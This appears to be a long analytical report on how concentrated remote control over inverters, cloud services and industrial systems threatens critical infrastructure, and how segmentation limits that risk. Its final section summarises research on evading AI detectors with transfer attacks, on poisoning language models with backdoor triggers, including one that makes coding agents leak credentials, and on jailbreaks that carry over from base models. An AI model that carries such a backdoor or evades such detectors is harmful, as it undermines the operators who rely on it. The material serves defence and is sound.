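Each manufacturer's installed capacity was not readily available, so DNV used shipments to Europe between 2015 and 2023 to estimate who exceeded 3 GW. It assumed that each manufacturer could reach 70% of the capacity it had shipped. By this estimate, Huawei could command about 80 GW, its Chinese competitor Sungrow 38 GW and the German company SMA 21 GW. DNV's text counts seven manufacturers above 10 GW and 13 above 5 GW, but its shipment figures give six and 12. The discrepancy does not affect the main finding, because the same figures put 13 manufacturers above 3 GW.

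The 70% figure is probably too low for rooftops, since DNV believes that over 90% of small systems are online. It may be too high for large solar parks, where manufacturers usually lose direct access once the park is running, though they still supply its software. The totals also measure capacity rather than output. Solar panels rarely all produce their full output together, and they produce nothing at night, so the power Huawei could remove from the grid is usually less than 80 GW.

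### Dividing 12 GW

The invented manufacturer commands four times the reserve. Four equal groups of 3 GW would each be as large as the whole reserve, so it needs at least five separately authorised groups, of 2.4 GW each. In general, a reach *R* and a ceiling *C* require

*n* = ⌊*R*/*C*⌋ + 1

groups if each must stay below the ceiling, where the brackets mean rounding down. By this rule Huawei would need 27.

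Five groups leave only 0.6 GW of the reserve for other failures. If a 1.5 GW power station might fail at the same time, each group has to stay below 1.5 GW, which takes nine groups. The number of groups also has to rise as the fleet grows. Europe had around 337 GW of solar power in 2024, and SolarPower Europe expects the EU alone to have 816 GW by 2030. If the manufacturer's fleet grew in that proportion, from 12 GW to 29 GW, it would need ten groups instead of five.

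The division works only if the groups share no credential, key or update server. If two groups use the same update server, that server can reach 4.8 GW, which again exceeds the ceiling. DNV similarly recommends that a company be allowed to control more than the threshold only through isolated systems with no common cause of failure.

Five groups don't protect the grid from a manufacturer that holds the keys to all five, because it can use them together, whether its managers choose to or a government forces them. Preventing that requires someone else to hold part of the control. A Lithuanian law takes this approach. Manufacturers from countries that Lithuania considers high-risk can't directly access systems above 100 kilowatts, so a third party has to maintain and update them. The law applied to new systems from May 2025 and to existing ones from May 2026, and it doesn't ban the sale of any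 inverter.

### Why one operator cannot set the limit

Suppose ten utilities each own 1 GW of solar parks, and one manufacturer can command all the inverters. Each utility's inventory lists only its own 1 GW, which is well under the ceiling, so no utility can tell from its inventory that the manufacturer commands 10 GW. Nor could any of them make the manufacturer divide its control. The owners of rooftop systems, mostly households and small businesses, know even less. The manufacturer knows the total, but it would have to pay to divide its control, and most of the benefit would go to other users of the grid.

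A sector-wide ceiling therefore needs an authority that can collect figures from everyone and impose a limit. Part of the legal basis exists in the EU's network code on cybersecurity for electricity, which lets national authorities add organisations to the critical list if one attack could hit a group of them at once and the group's combined impact passes a threshold. But the rules generally apply to plant operators. A German operator can come under them at 104 megawatts, while a manufacturer with remote access to thousands of megawatts on rooftops may not, because it does not operate the plants. DNV proposed using the network code to close this gap, but left others to set the limit on manufacturers' access.

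Vendor concentration raises the same problem outside electricity. Pendleton and colleagues describe how a few very large cloud companies have come to hold much of the information and many of the systems that daily life depends on, and how investment in AI is also concentrated in a few companies. A hospital that moves its records to one of these clouds cannot know how many nearby hospitals have done the same.

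### Limits on control and limits on funding

One of DNV's two main recommendations was to limit control from abroad. Companies outside the EU would be allowed to control large numbers of devices only from places with comparable security, much as EU privacy law restricts where personal data may go. The limit would cover software updates as well as direct commands, because an update can contain an instruction that takes effect later.

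The European Commission instead began with funding, issuing guidance in April 2026 against spending EU money on projects that use inverters from high-risk suppliers. A Commission spokesperson explained the terms in pv magazine's *EU moves to restrict funding for projects using inverters from high-risk suppliers* (2026). Projects with an existing or planned connection to the EU grid must exclude these suppliers at once. This does not apply if a project was already in preparation, its backers notified the Commission by 1 May, and it came up for decision before 1 November. Projects outside the EU with no such connection have until 15 April 2027. The Commission can make exceptions, for example if a project would otherwise be delayed by more than a year.

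The guidance also covers money from the European Investment Bank and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, and the Commission enforces it through existing financial rules (Euronews, 2026). It applies to battery storage too, according to ESS News' *EU funding ban on high-risk inverters, including Chinese suppliers, extends to BESS* (2026). An EU official quoted in The Star's *Brussels bans Chinese inverters from EU-funded power projects* (2026) named the high-risk countries as China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

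Developers may still install Chinese inverters if they don't use EU money, though headlines like The Star's could be mistaken for announcing a general ban. CMS's *EU moves to restrict EU-backed financing for projects using high-risk inverters* pointed out that the Commission had not published the guidance in full. The press accounts therefore rest largely on what Commission officials told reporters, including an on-the-record confirmation in May reported in *Commission blocks EU funding for Huawei solar tech* (Clark and Martuscelli, 2026).

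The guidance will probably do little at first to reduce how much manufacturers can command. It does not affect inverters that are already installed. In S&P Global's *EU PV, storage inverter funding ban could reflect shift toward clean energy* (2026), the analyst Cormac Gilligan estimates that it will affect around 20% of projects, mostly utility-scale ones. Manufacturers usually have the least direct access to utility-scale projects.

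### Countries or suppliers

In January 2026 the Commission also proposed a broader law, the Cybersecurity Act 2. PV Tech's *EU’s revised cybersecurity law targets ‘high risk’ suppliers* describes a system for identifying high-risk countries and companies across 18 critical sectors and possibly phasing out products already in use. The Commission had tried a voluntary approach for 5G networks, with mixed results. pv magazine's *EU to ban Chinese inverters?* (2026) reports that some member states excluded Huawei and ZTE entirely while others only restricted them.

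The Act is still a proposal. In September a draft report from the European Parliament's industry committee suggested targeting individual suppliers instead of countries, according to pv magazine's *EU inverter restrictions could shift from countries to individual high-risk suppliers* (2026). In October an expert group advising the Commission recommended restrictions on high-risk suppliers in every part of the solar market, including plug-in panels (pv magazine, 2026). Those restrictions would cover the rooftop systems that the funding guidance largely misses, but the group's advice is not the Commission's position.

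In late November national governments dropped the power to designate countries as cyber security risks. *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China as cyber security risks* (Kitson, 2026) and *ΕΕ* (Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, 2026), from a Greek newspaper, both rely on a Politico report, so they do not confirm it independently. The Russian-language article *Страны ЕС отказались от идеи объявлять целые государства киберугрозой* (2026), which also relies on Politico, notes that the final text has yet to pass the legislative procedure. The EU could still exclude individual companies. It would also weigh "non-technical risks" from foreign countries when it assesses each sector, so a supplier's home country could still count against it.

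The best argument for designating countries is that a government may be able to direct several companies at once. DNV cites China's National Intelligence Law, which requires organisations to support intelligence work. Eight Chinese brands account for about 226 of the 350 GW in DNV's shipment figures. If they can reach 70% of that capacity, the total is about 158 GW. If one government could command all eight, the inventory should list them as one authority, and a regulator examining companies one by one might miss the total. However, DNV regards a conflict between Europe and China as very unlikely, and its testers have found no direct evidence of an intentional back door in an inverter. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament who works on the law, argued that the EU could lose geopolitical influence if it refused even to name high-risk states.

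Several governments feared that China would retaliate against their trade. The Netherlands asked the EU to consider the consequences of retaliation, in comments on the bill quoted by Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος. China told the World Trade Organization in June that it was arbitrary to exclude companies because of non-technical risks, according to *China raises grave concerns over EU's proposed laws at WTO meeting* (2026), an article in the Chinese state media outlet Global Times. The United States avoided singling out one country. In July it restricted all new models of foreign-made inverters except those approved by the Department of Homeland Security or the Department of Defense.

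A country list would also leave out large Western manufacturers. According to DNV's figures, SMA, SolarEdge and Fronius can each reach more than 10 GW, and a faulty update from SMA could affect about 21 GW whatever the EU decides about China. Excluding Chinese suppliers might increase the reach of the remaining ones if a few of them took over their business. A ceiling on capacity would apply to every supplier and avoid the diplomatic dispute, but it would not address several suppliers acting under one government. The EU would need some country assessment for that, even if it never published a list.

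### What the restrictions cost

Gilligan expects European inverters to cost perhaps 10% to 20% more, but says they make up a fairly small part of a project's cost. ESMC, a lobby group for European solar manufacturers, estimates that large projects would cost less than 2% more. Its members would gain from the restrictions, but its estimate is consistent with Gilligan's if inverters make up about a tenth of a project's cost. Supply also looks manageable, since Gilligan puts European demand at around 60 GW a year and thinks European factories could supply more than 50 GW of it.

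The Czech Solar Association objects mainly to the speed of the restrictions. Its director, Jan Krčmář, told S&P Global that European manufacturers already have offices and service centres in some countries but not in others, where developers may have to change both suppliers and designs. He wants the EU to study the effects country by country and phase the restrictions in.

These estimates cover new projects. Replacing working inverters would cost far more, and PV Tech's *EU’s delayed cybersecurity review could have big implications for solar* suggests that the EU might require it only at large plants, because a rule for households would be harder to defend politically. Rooftops hold 65% of Europe's solar capacity, and manufacturers have the most direct access there. Lithuania's approach leaves the inverters in place and changes who can command them. This also costs money, since DNV expects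 most sites to need a new communications gateway and a regulated company to manage it.

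## Dividing control by sector, region and site

An operator can use a ceiling on reach to work out how many groups it needs, but not which machines belong together or what the groups may still share. The hypothetical utility with 3,000 substations divided them equally between north and south, but both regions used the same login service, which undid the division. To keep a fault or an intruder in one region, the utility has to give each region its own network paths, credentials, policy store, update server, orchestrator and staff authority.

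### What each side needs of its own

Malware in the northern control room can attack any southern substation it can open a connection to, so the network paths come first. The minimum between two zones, according to the NCSC's *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, is a fixed list on routers and switches of which addresses and services may communicate. (The NCSC is Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which wrote the guidance with agencies from six other countries.)

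When two regions have separate credentials, an account created in one does not exist in the other. Password recovery has to be separate too, because a caller who deceives a help desk that resets passwords for both regions can get into either.

A second copy of the policy store or update server does not isolate a region if changes reach every copy automatically. Google Cloud had a policy database in every region, but each one accepted changes from the others within seconds. A southern store should take a northern change only after a person or an automatic check in the south has accepted it. The southern update server can fetch files from the same vendor as the northern one, but should hold them until they are released in the south. The NCSC would put update servers in a buffer network between the outside world and the OT, so that an intruder who takes one over has no direct route to the breakers.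 The orchestrator should hold keys only for machines in its own region.

Dividing control by region also means dividing staff access, which is easy to overlook. If an engineer has a separate account for each of two regions but uses both from one laptop, whoever controls the laptop controls both regions. The NCSC's rule is that a device used for administration must be trusted at least as much as the system it manages. Here that means a separate device for each region, and enough qualified people in each to cover nights and holidays. Staffing is probably the largest continuing cost of the arrangement.

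Even when control is divided by region, one team should see the alerts from every region, because an intruder who tries the same technique in all of them may cause what looks like only a minor incident in each. The NCSC advises that monitoring and analytics systems should be able to observe OT but not command it. Under that rule, a central team can watch every region without being able to control any of them, and each region's own staff or orchestrator decides whether to act on the team's findings. This is slower than Microsoft's approach of containing a compromised user on every device at once. The delay matters less when each region has separate credentials, because an account stolen in one region won't work in the others.

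The NCSC also recommends routing remote access through one hardened gateway instead of a separate connection for each supplier, because staff can monitor and repair one more easily than ten. This can work against segmentation, since an intruder who compromises a gateway serving every region could reach all of them, and the same guidance calls OT gateways high-value targets. One gateway per region, all built to the same design, seems a sensible compromise. Any design flaw would affect every gateway, but a stolen password or mistaken setting would affect only one.

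### Which lines to draw

| Division by | Contains | Does not contain | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sector, such as hospitals apart from power plants | A rule that suits one industry and harms another | A fault that hits every hospital | Slower sharing of new detection rules |
| Region | A regional administrator's mistake or stolen account | A fault that takes out neighbouring sites together | Control room and on-call staff in each region |
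| Site | Most faults and intrusions that start at one site | A defect in a product installed at every site | Hundreds of copies to configure, with few experts near any of them |
| Function, such as office, control and safety shutdown | An office infection that would otherwise reach the pumps | An error in one function at every site | Extra steps whenever data has to move between functions |
| Customer group | One harmful customer, or a change made for one group | A failure of the system that assigns customers to groups | A routing layer, and spare capacity in every group |

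The decision to divide control by sector falls mostly to vendors and governments, since most operators belong to only one sector. A security company that sells to both hospitals and power companies could give each industry its own policy store and update channel. Separate policies would help because a threat score high enough to justify isolating an accountant's laptop may not justify isolating the screen on which nurses watch heart monitors.

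Many industrial plants already divide their systems by function. This keeps problems in office systems from reaching the machinery, but it does not limit how many sites one authority can control. A utility could completely separate its safety systems from its email and still manage the safety systems of all 3,000 substations from one console, so it also needs to divide control by region or site.

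The choice between regions and customer groups depends on whether neighbouring sites work as one system or can stand in for each other. Power lines and water mains connect neighbouring sites, and staff have to control connected equipment together, which favours dividing control by region. Hospitals in the same city can take each other's patients. If they all belong to one segment, a single bad policy could leave ambulances with nowhere nearby to go, so it would be better to put neighbouring hospitals in different groups.

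The work grows quickly as the segments get smaller. Dividing each of five regions into two functions makes ten segments. If each has its own version of the six things listed above, the utility has 60 to maintain and test. Treating every substation as a full segment would require 18,000, even without dividing by function, and no utility has the staff for that. Utilities therefore usually divide control by site less fully, with regional staff managing each substation but leaving it enough local control to run without them.

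### Zones and conduits

IEC 62443, the international family of standards for securing industrial control systems, describes these divisions in terms of zones and conduits. *How to Define Zones and Conduits*, published by ISAGCA, an industry alliance that promotes the standards, defines a zone as a group of assets with the same cybersecurity requirements. The International Society of Automation (ISA, 2020) defines a conduit as a logical grouping of communication channels that connects two or more zones and shares common security requirements. At a waterworks, the controllers that dose chlorine could form one zone and the office computers another. The filtered link that carries readings from the controllers to the office would be a conduit.

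Under Part 3-2 of the standard, an engineer defines the system, partitions it into zones and conduits, and assesses the risk to each one. The engineer then sets a target security level for each and documents the requirements. In ISAGCA's article, the consultant Maximillian Kon stresses that engineers partition the system twice, first roughly, using elementary criteria, and then again by revising that division after a detailed risk study. He thinks many people wrongly stop at the rough version. After the study, every zone and conduit has a target level and a current one, and the gap between them shows how much work is left.

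Conduits also give staff known places to filter traffic or cut it off, but there can be many of them. Kon notes that a single industrial controller can easily connect to ten or more. Some operators go further and control traffic between individual devices, which the NCSC calls micro-segmentation. A sensor could then communicate with its own controller but not with the sensor next to it.

A zone is not necessarily a segment in the sense used here. Three hundred pumping stations with identical security requirements could form a single zone under one administrator and still meet the definition. The IEC, which publishes the standard internationally, describes a zone as a grouping of assets based on risk. That gives an assessor grounds for splitting the stations, because losing all 300 is a much larger risk than losing 30. The operator can make this explicit by setting a maximum capacity for each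 zone. Zones may contain sub-zones, so the operator can add one for each region without redrawing the whole diagram. An auditor who sees only a zone diagram should still ask how many sites each administrator can control.

### Cells in cloud systems

Cloud engineers usually divide services by customer group. Amazon Web Services' *Reducing the Scope of Impact with Cell-Based Architecture* (2024) describes a cell as a complete copy of a service, with its own servers and database, that handles a share of the customers. A router uses information in each request, such as the customer's number, to send it to the right cell. If one of ten equal cells fails, 90% of requests are unaffected.

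Each cell has a fixed maximum size, so the company adds cells as it grows instead of enlarging existing ones. A utility could cap the size of its regions in the same way. Smaller cells limit the damage further, down to 1% of customers with a hundred cells, but a hundred cells are harder to run than ten and gain less from economies of scale.

AWS accepts that cells alone should make failures smaller but proportionately more frequent, as with the twenty regions. It argues that cells do better than this in practice because engineers can learn a small cell's limits by overloading it in a test until it breaks, which is impractical to do regularly with a very large service. The argument is plausible, but it depends on operators running the tests.

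AWS warns in *REL10-BP04 Use bulkhead architectures to limit scope of impact* (2022) that interactions between cells reduce the expected gain, and that a complicated method of assigning customers to cells only moves the problem into the service that does the assigning. That service, the router, is the one component all the cells share, so AWS recommends keeping it as simple as possible. AWS also lists drawbacks that would apply outside the cloud: more complexity, higher infrastructure costs and the need for specialised tools.

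### Shuffle sharding

A cloud company can further reduce the harm one customer can cause by assigning customers different combinations of servers. AWS's *Workload isolation using shuffle-sharding*, by Colm MacCárthaigh, explains the method using an example with eight servers.

Suppose the company first divides the eight servers into four fixed pairs and assigns a quarter of its customers to each pair. If one customer then sends requests that crash any server handling them, both servers in that customer's pair fail and 25% of customers lose service.

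The company could instead assign each customer a pair at random from all the possible pairs. The number of pairs is

C(8, 2) = (8 × 7) / 2 = 28

Now only the customers with the same pair as the harmful customer lose both servers, about 3.6% of the total (1 in 28). Another 43% (12 in 28) lose one server, but they still have service if their programs retry on the other one and it has room. With customers spread evenly, the load on each of the six surviving servers rises by two sevenths, or about 29%, so the company needs at least that much spare capacity.

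The number of possible server combinations grows rapidly as the number of servers increases. Amazon's Route 53, which translates website names into network addresses, assigns each customer's domain four of 2,048 virtual servers. That allows about 730 billion combinations, enough for Amazon to ensure that no two domains share more than two servers.

Shuffle sharding limits harm that arrives in one customer's requests, because those requests reach only that customer's servers. A faulty update goes from the update server to all eight servers, so all 28 pairs lose both servers at once. A bad policy or a stolen administrator account would have the same effect.

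The method could increase the damage in a system that sends commands. A website customer is safe as long as one of two servers works, but a pump that obeys two controllers is at risk if either sends a false order. An attacker who takes over both servers of a fixed pair can reach 25% of the customers. With random pairs, an attacker who takes over two servers can reach 46%, because 13 of the 28 possible pairs include at least one of them.

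| Event | Fixed pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| One customer's requests crash both its servers | 25% of customers lose service | 3.6% lose service |
| An attacker sends false orders from two paired servers | 25% of customers at risk | 46% at risk |
| A faulty update reaches all eight servers | 100% lose service | 100% lose service |

### A region that other regions depended on

AWS also divides its cloud into regions, and says in its guide to cells that an outage is highly unlikely to span several of them. But in October 2025 a failure in Northern Virginia affected some services in other regions. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces the failure to the automation behind DynamoDB, a database that many other Amazon services use.

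Programs find the database through the domain name system, the internet's address directory. One program listed the database's current addresses, and three copies of a second program, in three separate groups of data centres, entered the lists in the directory. Late on 19 October, one copy was running unusually slowly and wrote an old list over a newer one just as another copy was deleting old lists. The deletion removed every address for the regional database, and the automation could not repair the entry. Running three independent copies protected Amazon against the loss of a data centre, but all three could change the same entry.

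Engineers restored the database's addresses in under three hours, but the disruption lasted about fourteen and a half hours in total. The Pragmatic Engineer's *How AWS deals with a major outage* reports that thousands of sites and apps crashed or slowed down, including Signal and Snapchat. Much of this damage probably occurred because companies had chosen to run their services in Northern Virginia, so it is not evidence that the boundaries between regions failed.

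The clearer evidence comes from Redshift, Amazon's service for analysing large amounts of data. For about an hour and a half, customers in every region who logged in through Amazon's general identity service could not run queries, because Redshift was looking up their user groups in Northern Virginia. AWS describes this as a defect. Customers with accounts local to their own Redshift system were not affected. Some customers outside Northern Virginia also could not sign in to the console they use to manage their servers.

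After the outage, AWS switched off the address automation worldwide until it could fix the fault. Each region had its own directory entry, but other regions ran the same software and presumably had the same latent defect.

### Two sites and seventeen control centres

The American air-traffic outage of 13 November 2026 spread through the network itself. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) directs flights between airports from 22 regional centres. According to the agency's account in Halldale's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026), excess network traffic from a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, and a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, disrupted radar feeds and aircraft communications at 17 of these centres.

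The network received about 200 to 250 connection attempts a second. This destabilised the FAA's older equipment, though a modern web server could handle it easily. The network recovered when L3Harris, the company that runs it, blocked both sites. L3Harris had been installing a new router at El Dorado, which is an obvious possible cause, but the FAA was still investigating the root cause when it issued the statement.

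Each centre has its own staff and airspace, so authority was divided by region. But the centres shared a telecommunications network, and apparently nothing on it stopped two sites from overloading equipment across most of the country. Limiting the traffic each site could send might have kept the problem local. The FAA instead switched off the broadcast function, which sends a message to many devices at once, on the routers where the problem began and on about 60 similar ones.

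The FAA halted departures nationwide from about 3:30 p.m. to 8:15 p.m. Eastern time. *Legacy tech issue led to FAA's nationwide ground stop* (Konkel, 2026) reports more than 10,000 delayed flights. Airlines and other operators cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, though not all because of the ground stop. Officials found no sign of a cyberattack and no connection to that week's Microsoft 365 outage, in which partitions also failed.

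### When the centre is silent

The FAA could stop aircraft from taking off, but about 3,500 were already in the air. Controllers used the radios and radar feeds that still worked to land them all safely. When a segment loses its central systems, its operators also have to choose what to stop and what to keep running, and the same choice may not suit every function.

By default, a segment usually carries on with the last instructions it received. AWS designs cells to do this, and in the October outage, servers already running in Northern Virginia kept running, although customers had difficulty starting new ones for hours. When an activity needs a new decision from the centre, the segment can *fail stale* (keep the last good settings), *fail open* (let the activity through unchecked) or *fail closed* (stop the activity).

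A water company might send each pumping station a daily schedule from a central system. If the connection drops, the station should fail stale, meaning it keeps using the last schedule it received, because yesterday's schedule will roughly suit today's demand and a large reservoir takes hours to fill or empty. A float switch wired directly to the pump should still stop it when the reservoir is full, even if the schedule has the pump running.

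At a substation, a remote order to disconnect a line should fail closed if the equipment cannot verify who sent it. The substation refuses the order and the line continues to carry power. Its protective relays, which measure the current themselves, can still disconnect the line after a short circuit. (Electrical engineers use the word differently: a closed breaker is one that lets current through.)

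If a hospital loses contact with the service that checks nurses' logins for suspicious activity, access to patient records on the ward should fail open. A delay could injure a patient, while the hospital can investigate an improper login afterwards if it keeps a local log. The same hospital might want remote changes to its infusion pumps to fail closed, so it should choose a setting for each action rather than one for the whole hospital.

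Attackers can exploit these defaults. If a system fails open, they may cut its connection first, and a segment that fails stale will keep accepting a stolen password that the centre has cancelled. An operator could make credentials expire after a day without contact, but a longer central outage would then disable every segment at about the same time.

Amazon had a similar problem when credentials on some Redshift machines expired during the outage. The automation tried to replace the machines but couldn't, because new servers were unavailable. AWS finished restoring the affected systems more than 25 hours after the database recovered. Letting each segment renew its own credentials would avoid the problem, and staggering the expiry dates would at least spread the failures over time.

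The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2025) encourages operators to be able to isolate vital OT from the internet and other networks for three months while maintaining critical services. A plant would miss that target if its credentials lasted 24 hours and only headquarters could renew them, because they would expire by the second day of isolation.

In May 2026, CISA started an American initiative, also called CI Fortify. It asks operators to prepare to operate safely in isolation for weeks or months, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational*. Crowell & Moring's *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026) notes that the initiative isn't binding. CISA asks operators to assume that telecommunications, the internet and their vendors may be unreliable,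 and that attackers may already be inside the OT network.

In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) and its international partners published a practical guide to isolation. WaterISAC's *CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance* (2026), a summary for water companies, describes the first steps as identifying vital systems and critical customers, then sorting networks by how critical and trusted they are.

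Good segmentation lets an operator respond without cutting off a whole site. The NCSC explains that an operator with well-separated connections can block one compromised supplier and leave the others connected. On a flat network, where every device can reach every other, the operator may have to remove all outside connections. The NCSC also wants companies with many sites to plan for isolating them all at once, with exceptions for data whose loss would be dangerous or have a national impact.

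### When the centre is wrong

A segment can use a timer to detect when instructions stop arriving, but the timer won't catch a wrong instruction that arrives on time and in the right format. Amazon's customer support site had this problem during the October outage. The site moved to another region as planned, and it was designed to bypass the system that holds account details if that system failed to respond. Instead, the system responded with invalid answers, and the site locked out legitimate customers for almost three hours. Cloudflare's older proxy had a similar problem when it gave every visitor a score of zero.

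Amazon's load balancers, which spread traffic across servers, also acted on wrong information. Their automatic health checks tested some new servers before their network settings had arrived. The checks alternated between failing and passing, so the automation repeatedly removed working equipment from service and put it back. Engineers eventually turned off the part of the automation that moved traffic away from whole groups of data centres, and the connection errors stopped.

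To guard against wrong instructions, a segment needs limits that the centre cannot change, such as the float switch. A substation could also compare orders with its own measurements and block any order to disconnect a healthy line unless someone on site confirms it. Such limits will sometimes block a correct but unusual instruction, so local staff need a way to override them.

### Sending data out without letting commands in

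*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which CISA and other agencies published on 3 December 2025, applies the same ideas to AI systems. This voluntary guidance recommends that the plant push data out to the AI system rather than give the system standing access to the OT network.

The plant's controllers send their readings to a historian, a database of past measurements. The plant copies these records to a second historian in the buffer network, where the AI system reads them. If the AI system recommends replacing a bearing or reducing the pressure, an engineer considers the recommendation and makes any change from inside the plant. Someone who takes over the AI system can give the engineer bad advice but cannot operate a valve.

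The NCSC wants every connection to start from inside the OT network, so that outsiders cannot open one. But a device that connects to its manufacturer's cloud can receive commands over that connection. A data diode prevents this because its hardware can carry data in only one direction, which a mistaken setting cannot change. The plant then needs a separate, protected route for software updates and remote repairs.

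Some operators will still want AI to control equipment directly. CISA and the Australian Cyber Security Centre advise limiting such control when there is no human in the loop, both for safety and because AI may respond too slowly for some processes. Where a model does change control logic, they suggest using safety thresholds or readings from other sensors to decide when a person must intervene. They also say that large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in OT.

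Every process that uses AI should be able to return to conventional automation or manual control. The agencies want operators to decide in advance what will trigger that return, such as the model's performance falling below a threshold, and to write emergency procedures that include ways to bypass or replace the AI. Operators should also ask vendors whether a product works without a continuous connection to the vendor's cloud, and should remain able to turn off its AI features.

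The guidance warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills they need when it fails. It recommends teaching them to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as voltage readings, vibration or what they can see and hear. A plant that counts on manual operation as its fallback would also have to schedule some shifts without the AI so that staff stay in practice.

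## When every segment runs the same AI model

Suppose the utility with 3,000 substations finishes dividing control, so that its north and south regions share no login service, update server or network path, but both still use the same model to detect attacks. Two copies of a model with the same weights, the numbers learned in training, give the same input the same score. If a meter manufacturer changes the format of a routine message and the model mistakes the new format for an attack, the orchestrators in both regions will isolate the computers that receive it. Separate networks and passwords won't prevent this, because nothing has to cross from one region to the other.

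A shared error like this can come from an unintended blind spot, an input an attacker crafted to fool the model, or a hidden trigger planted during training. Buying a different product for each region may not remove any of these causes, because products with different names sometimes contain the same upstream model.

### Blind spots

*PIDS-Bench* (2026) evaluates detectors of prompt injection, which is text that hides instructions to an AI system in something the system reads, such as an email. Every detector architecture tested wrongly flagged harmless writing about security. Even with tuned thresholds, all of them flagged well over 10% of a set of difficult harmless examples. The paper tentatively attributes this to the detectors reacting to words that often appear in attacks, whether or not the text contains an instruction.

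A hospital group could have this problem when its security office emails every site a warning about a new kind of attack. If the detector can suspend the accounts of suspicious senders, the warning might trigger it at every hospital on the same morning.

### Inputs made to fool the model

Attackers rarely have a copy of the defender's model, but they can build a substitute, find an input that fools the substitute, and try it on the defender's model. Researchers call this a transfer attack. When all segments run exact copies of the model with the same settings, an attacker who gets an input past one copy can reuse it against all the others.

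In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) measured how much less often attacks developed on a substitute detector work when the target detector is different. They used seven detectors of malicious Android apps and three ways of describing an app to a detector. In one test, they altered malware until it got past the substitute, then sent the same file to the target. In another, the attack software learned general tactics on the substitute and could make up to 20 attempts per file on the target, learning only whether each one was blocked.

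| How the target differed from the substitute | Same file gets through | Adaptive attack gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Different training data only | 59% | 97% |
| Training data from a different year | 59% | 97% |
| Different architecture | 45% | 87% |
| Different description of the app | 43% | 79% |
| All of these | 41% | 73% |

An exact copy would let every such file through, so training the same design on separate data already helps considerably, cutting the figure to 59%. Changing everything else as well only lowers it to 41%. One detector, trained by reinforcement learning, a method based on trial and reward, let through only 4% of reused files when everything else differed too. The adaptive attack still got past it 41% of the time.

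Detectors of network intrusions show a similar weakness. Alatawi (2026), in *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, used eight methods to disguise malicious traffic from one neural network, then tried the results on 15 models. The three most transferable methods had median success rates of 82% to 88%. Letting several models vote did not help: a majority vote among the models that did best on ordinary traffic let 60% of the disguised attacks through, while the average for single models was 56%. (The paper's summary gives a starting average of 41%.)

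Training the voting models on disguised attacks cut the attacks' success rate to 3%, but the test used the same eight methods as the training. Alatawi also altered numerical summaries of the traffic rather than the traffic itself, so a real attacker might be unable to make some of the changes. McFadden and colleagues found that this kind of training quickly becomes much less effective when attackers acquire new tools. Their hardened detectors let through 9% of files from an attacker with the tools the defenders had trained against, but 91% when the attacker had twice as many tools.

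Attackers may not need sophisticated methods either. *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma* (Alevcan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) found that a simple one-step attack on malware detectors transferred better than more elaborate attacks, which fitted the substitute model too closely. According to *Phantomware* (2026), transfer is also more likely when the two detectors have similar designs and training data, as they would if several regions bought from one supplier.

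### Planted triggers

A trigger is a word or pattern that makes an otherwise normal model misbehave. An attacker who planted one in a defensive model could use it whenever they chose, in every region at once.

Many models learn from text on the public web, where anyone can publish. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), working at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights). At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a trigger, while 100 were not. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the text, which would be an enormous amount for a large model.

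The trigger in these models only made them produce gibberish, so the experiment does not show that 250 documents could plant something more complicated, such as an order to isolate every computer in a region. Further training on clean text weakened a similar trigger, which suggests that each region might remove one by retraining the model on its own data.

In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) planted a trigger that made AI coding agents send secret credentials to an attacker. Further training on harmless examples cut the trigger's success rate from 100% to 20% in a model with 7 billion parameters and to 7% in one with 30 billion. A later round of reinforcement learning barely changed these rates. When the researchers prepared the trigger in advance to survive retraining, it still worked 76% of the time in the smaller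 model and 36% in the larger one.

None of the 100 clean inputs in each test activated the trigger. A poisoned model could therefore pass ordinary tests, and even a trial on a small group of machines, if the trigger did not appear.

### One model under several names

In March 2026 Cursor, a company that makes AI tools for programmers, confirmed that its new Composer 2 model was based on Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), it did so only after users spotted references to Kimi. A Cursor executive said that the base model accounted for about a quarter of the computing power that went into the final model. Building on another company's model is common and often sensible, but a customer who used Composer in one region and Kimi in another could have been running related models without knowing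 it.

Later training by the second company does not remove all of the base model's weaknesses. *One Leak Away* (2025) reports that prompts designed to defeat a public base model's safety training also work on products derived from it, and work significantly better than prompts designed on unrelated models. An operator should therefore ask suppliers which base model they use and record it in the inventory, as it would a shared login service.

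### Separate authors, similar mistakes

Models that aren't derived from a shared base model can still fail together. Engineers met this problem long before they used machine learning, in N-version programming, where several teams write the same program separately and the system takes a majority vote of the results. The expected gain in reliability depends on the programs failing independently.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program first had to pass 200 acceptance tests, and then the researchers ran all 27 on the same million cases. The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 succeeded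 on more than 99.9% of the cases.

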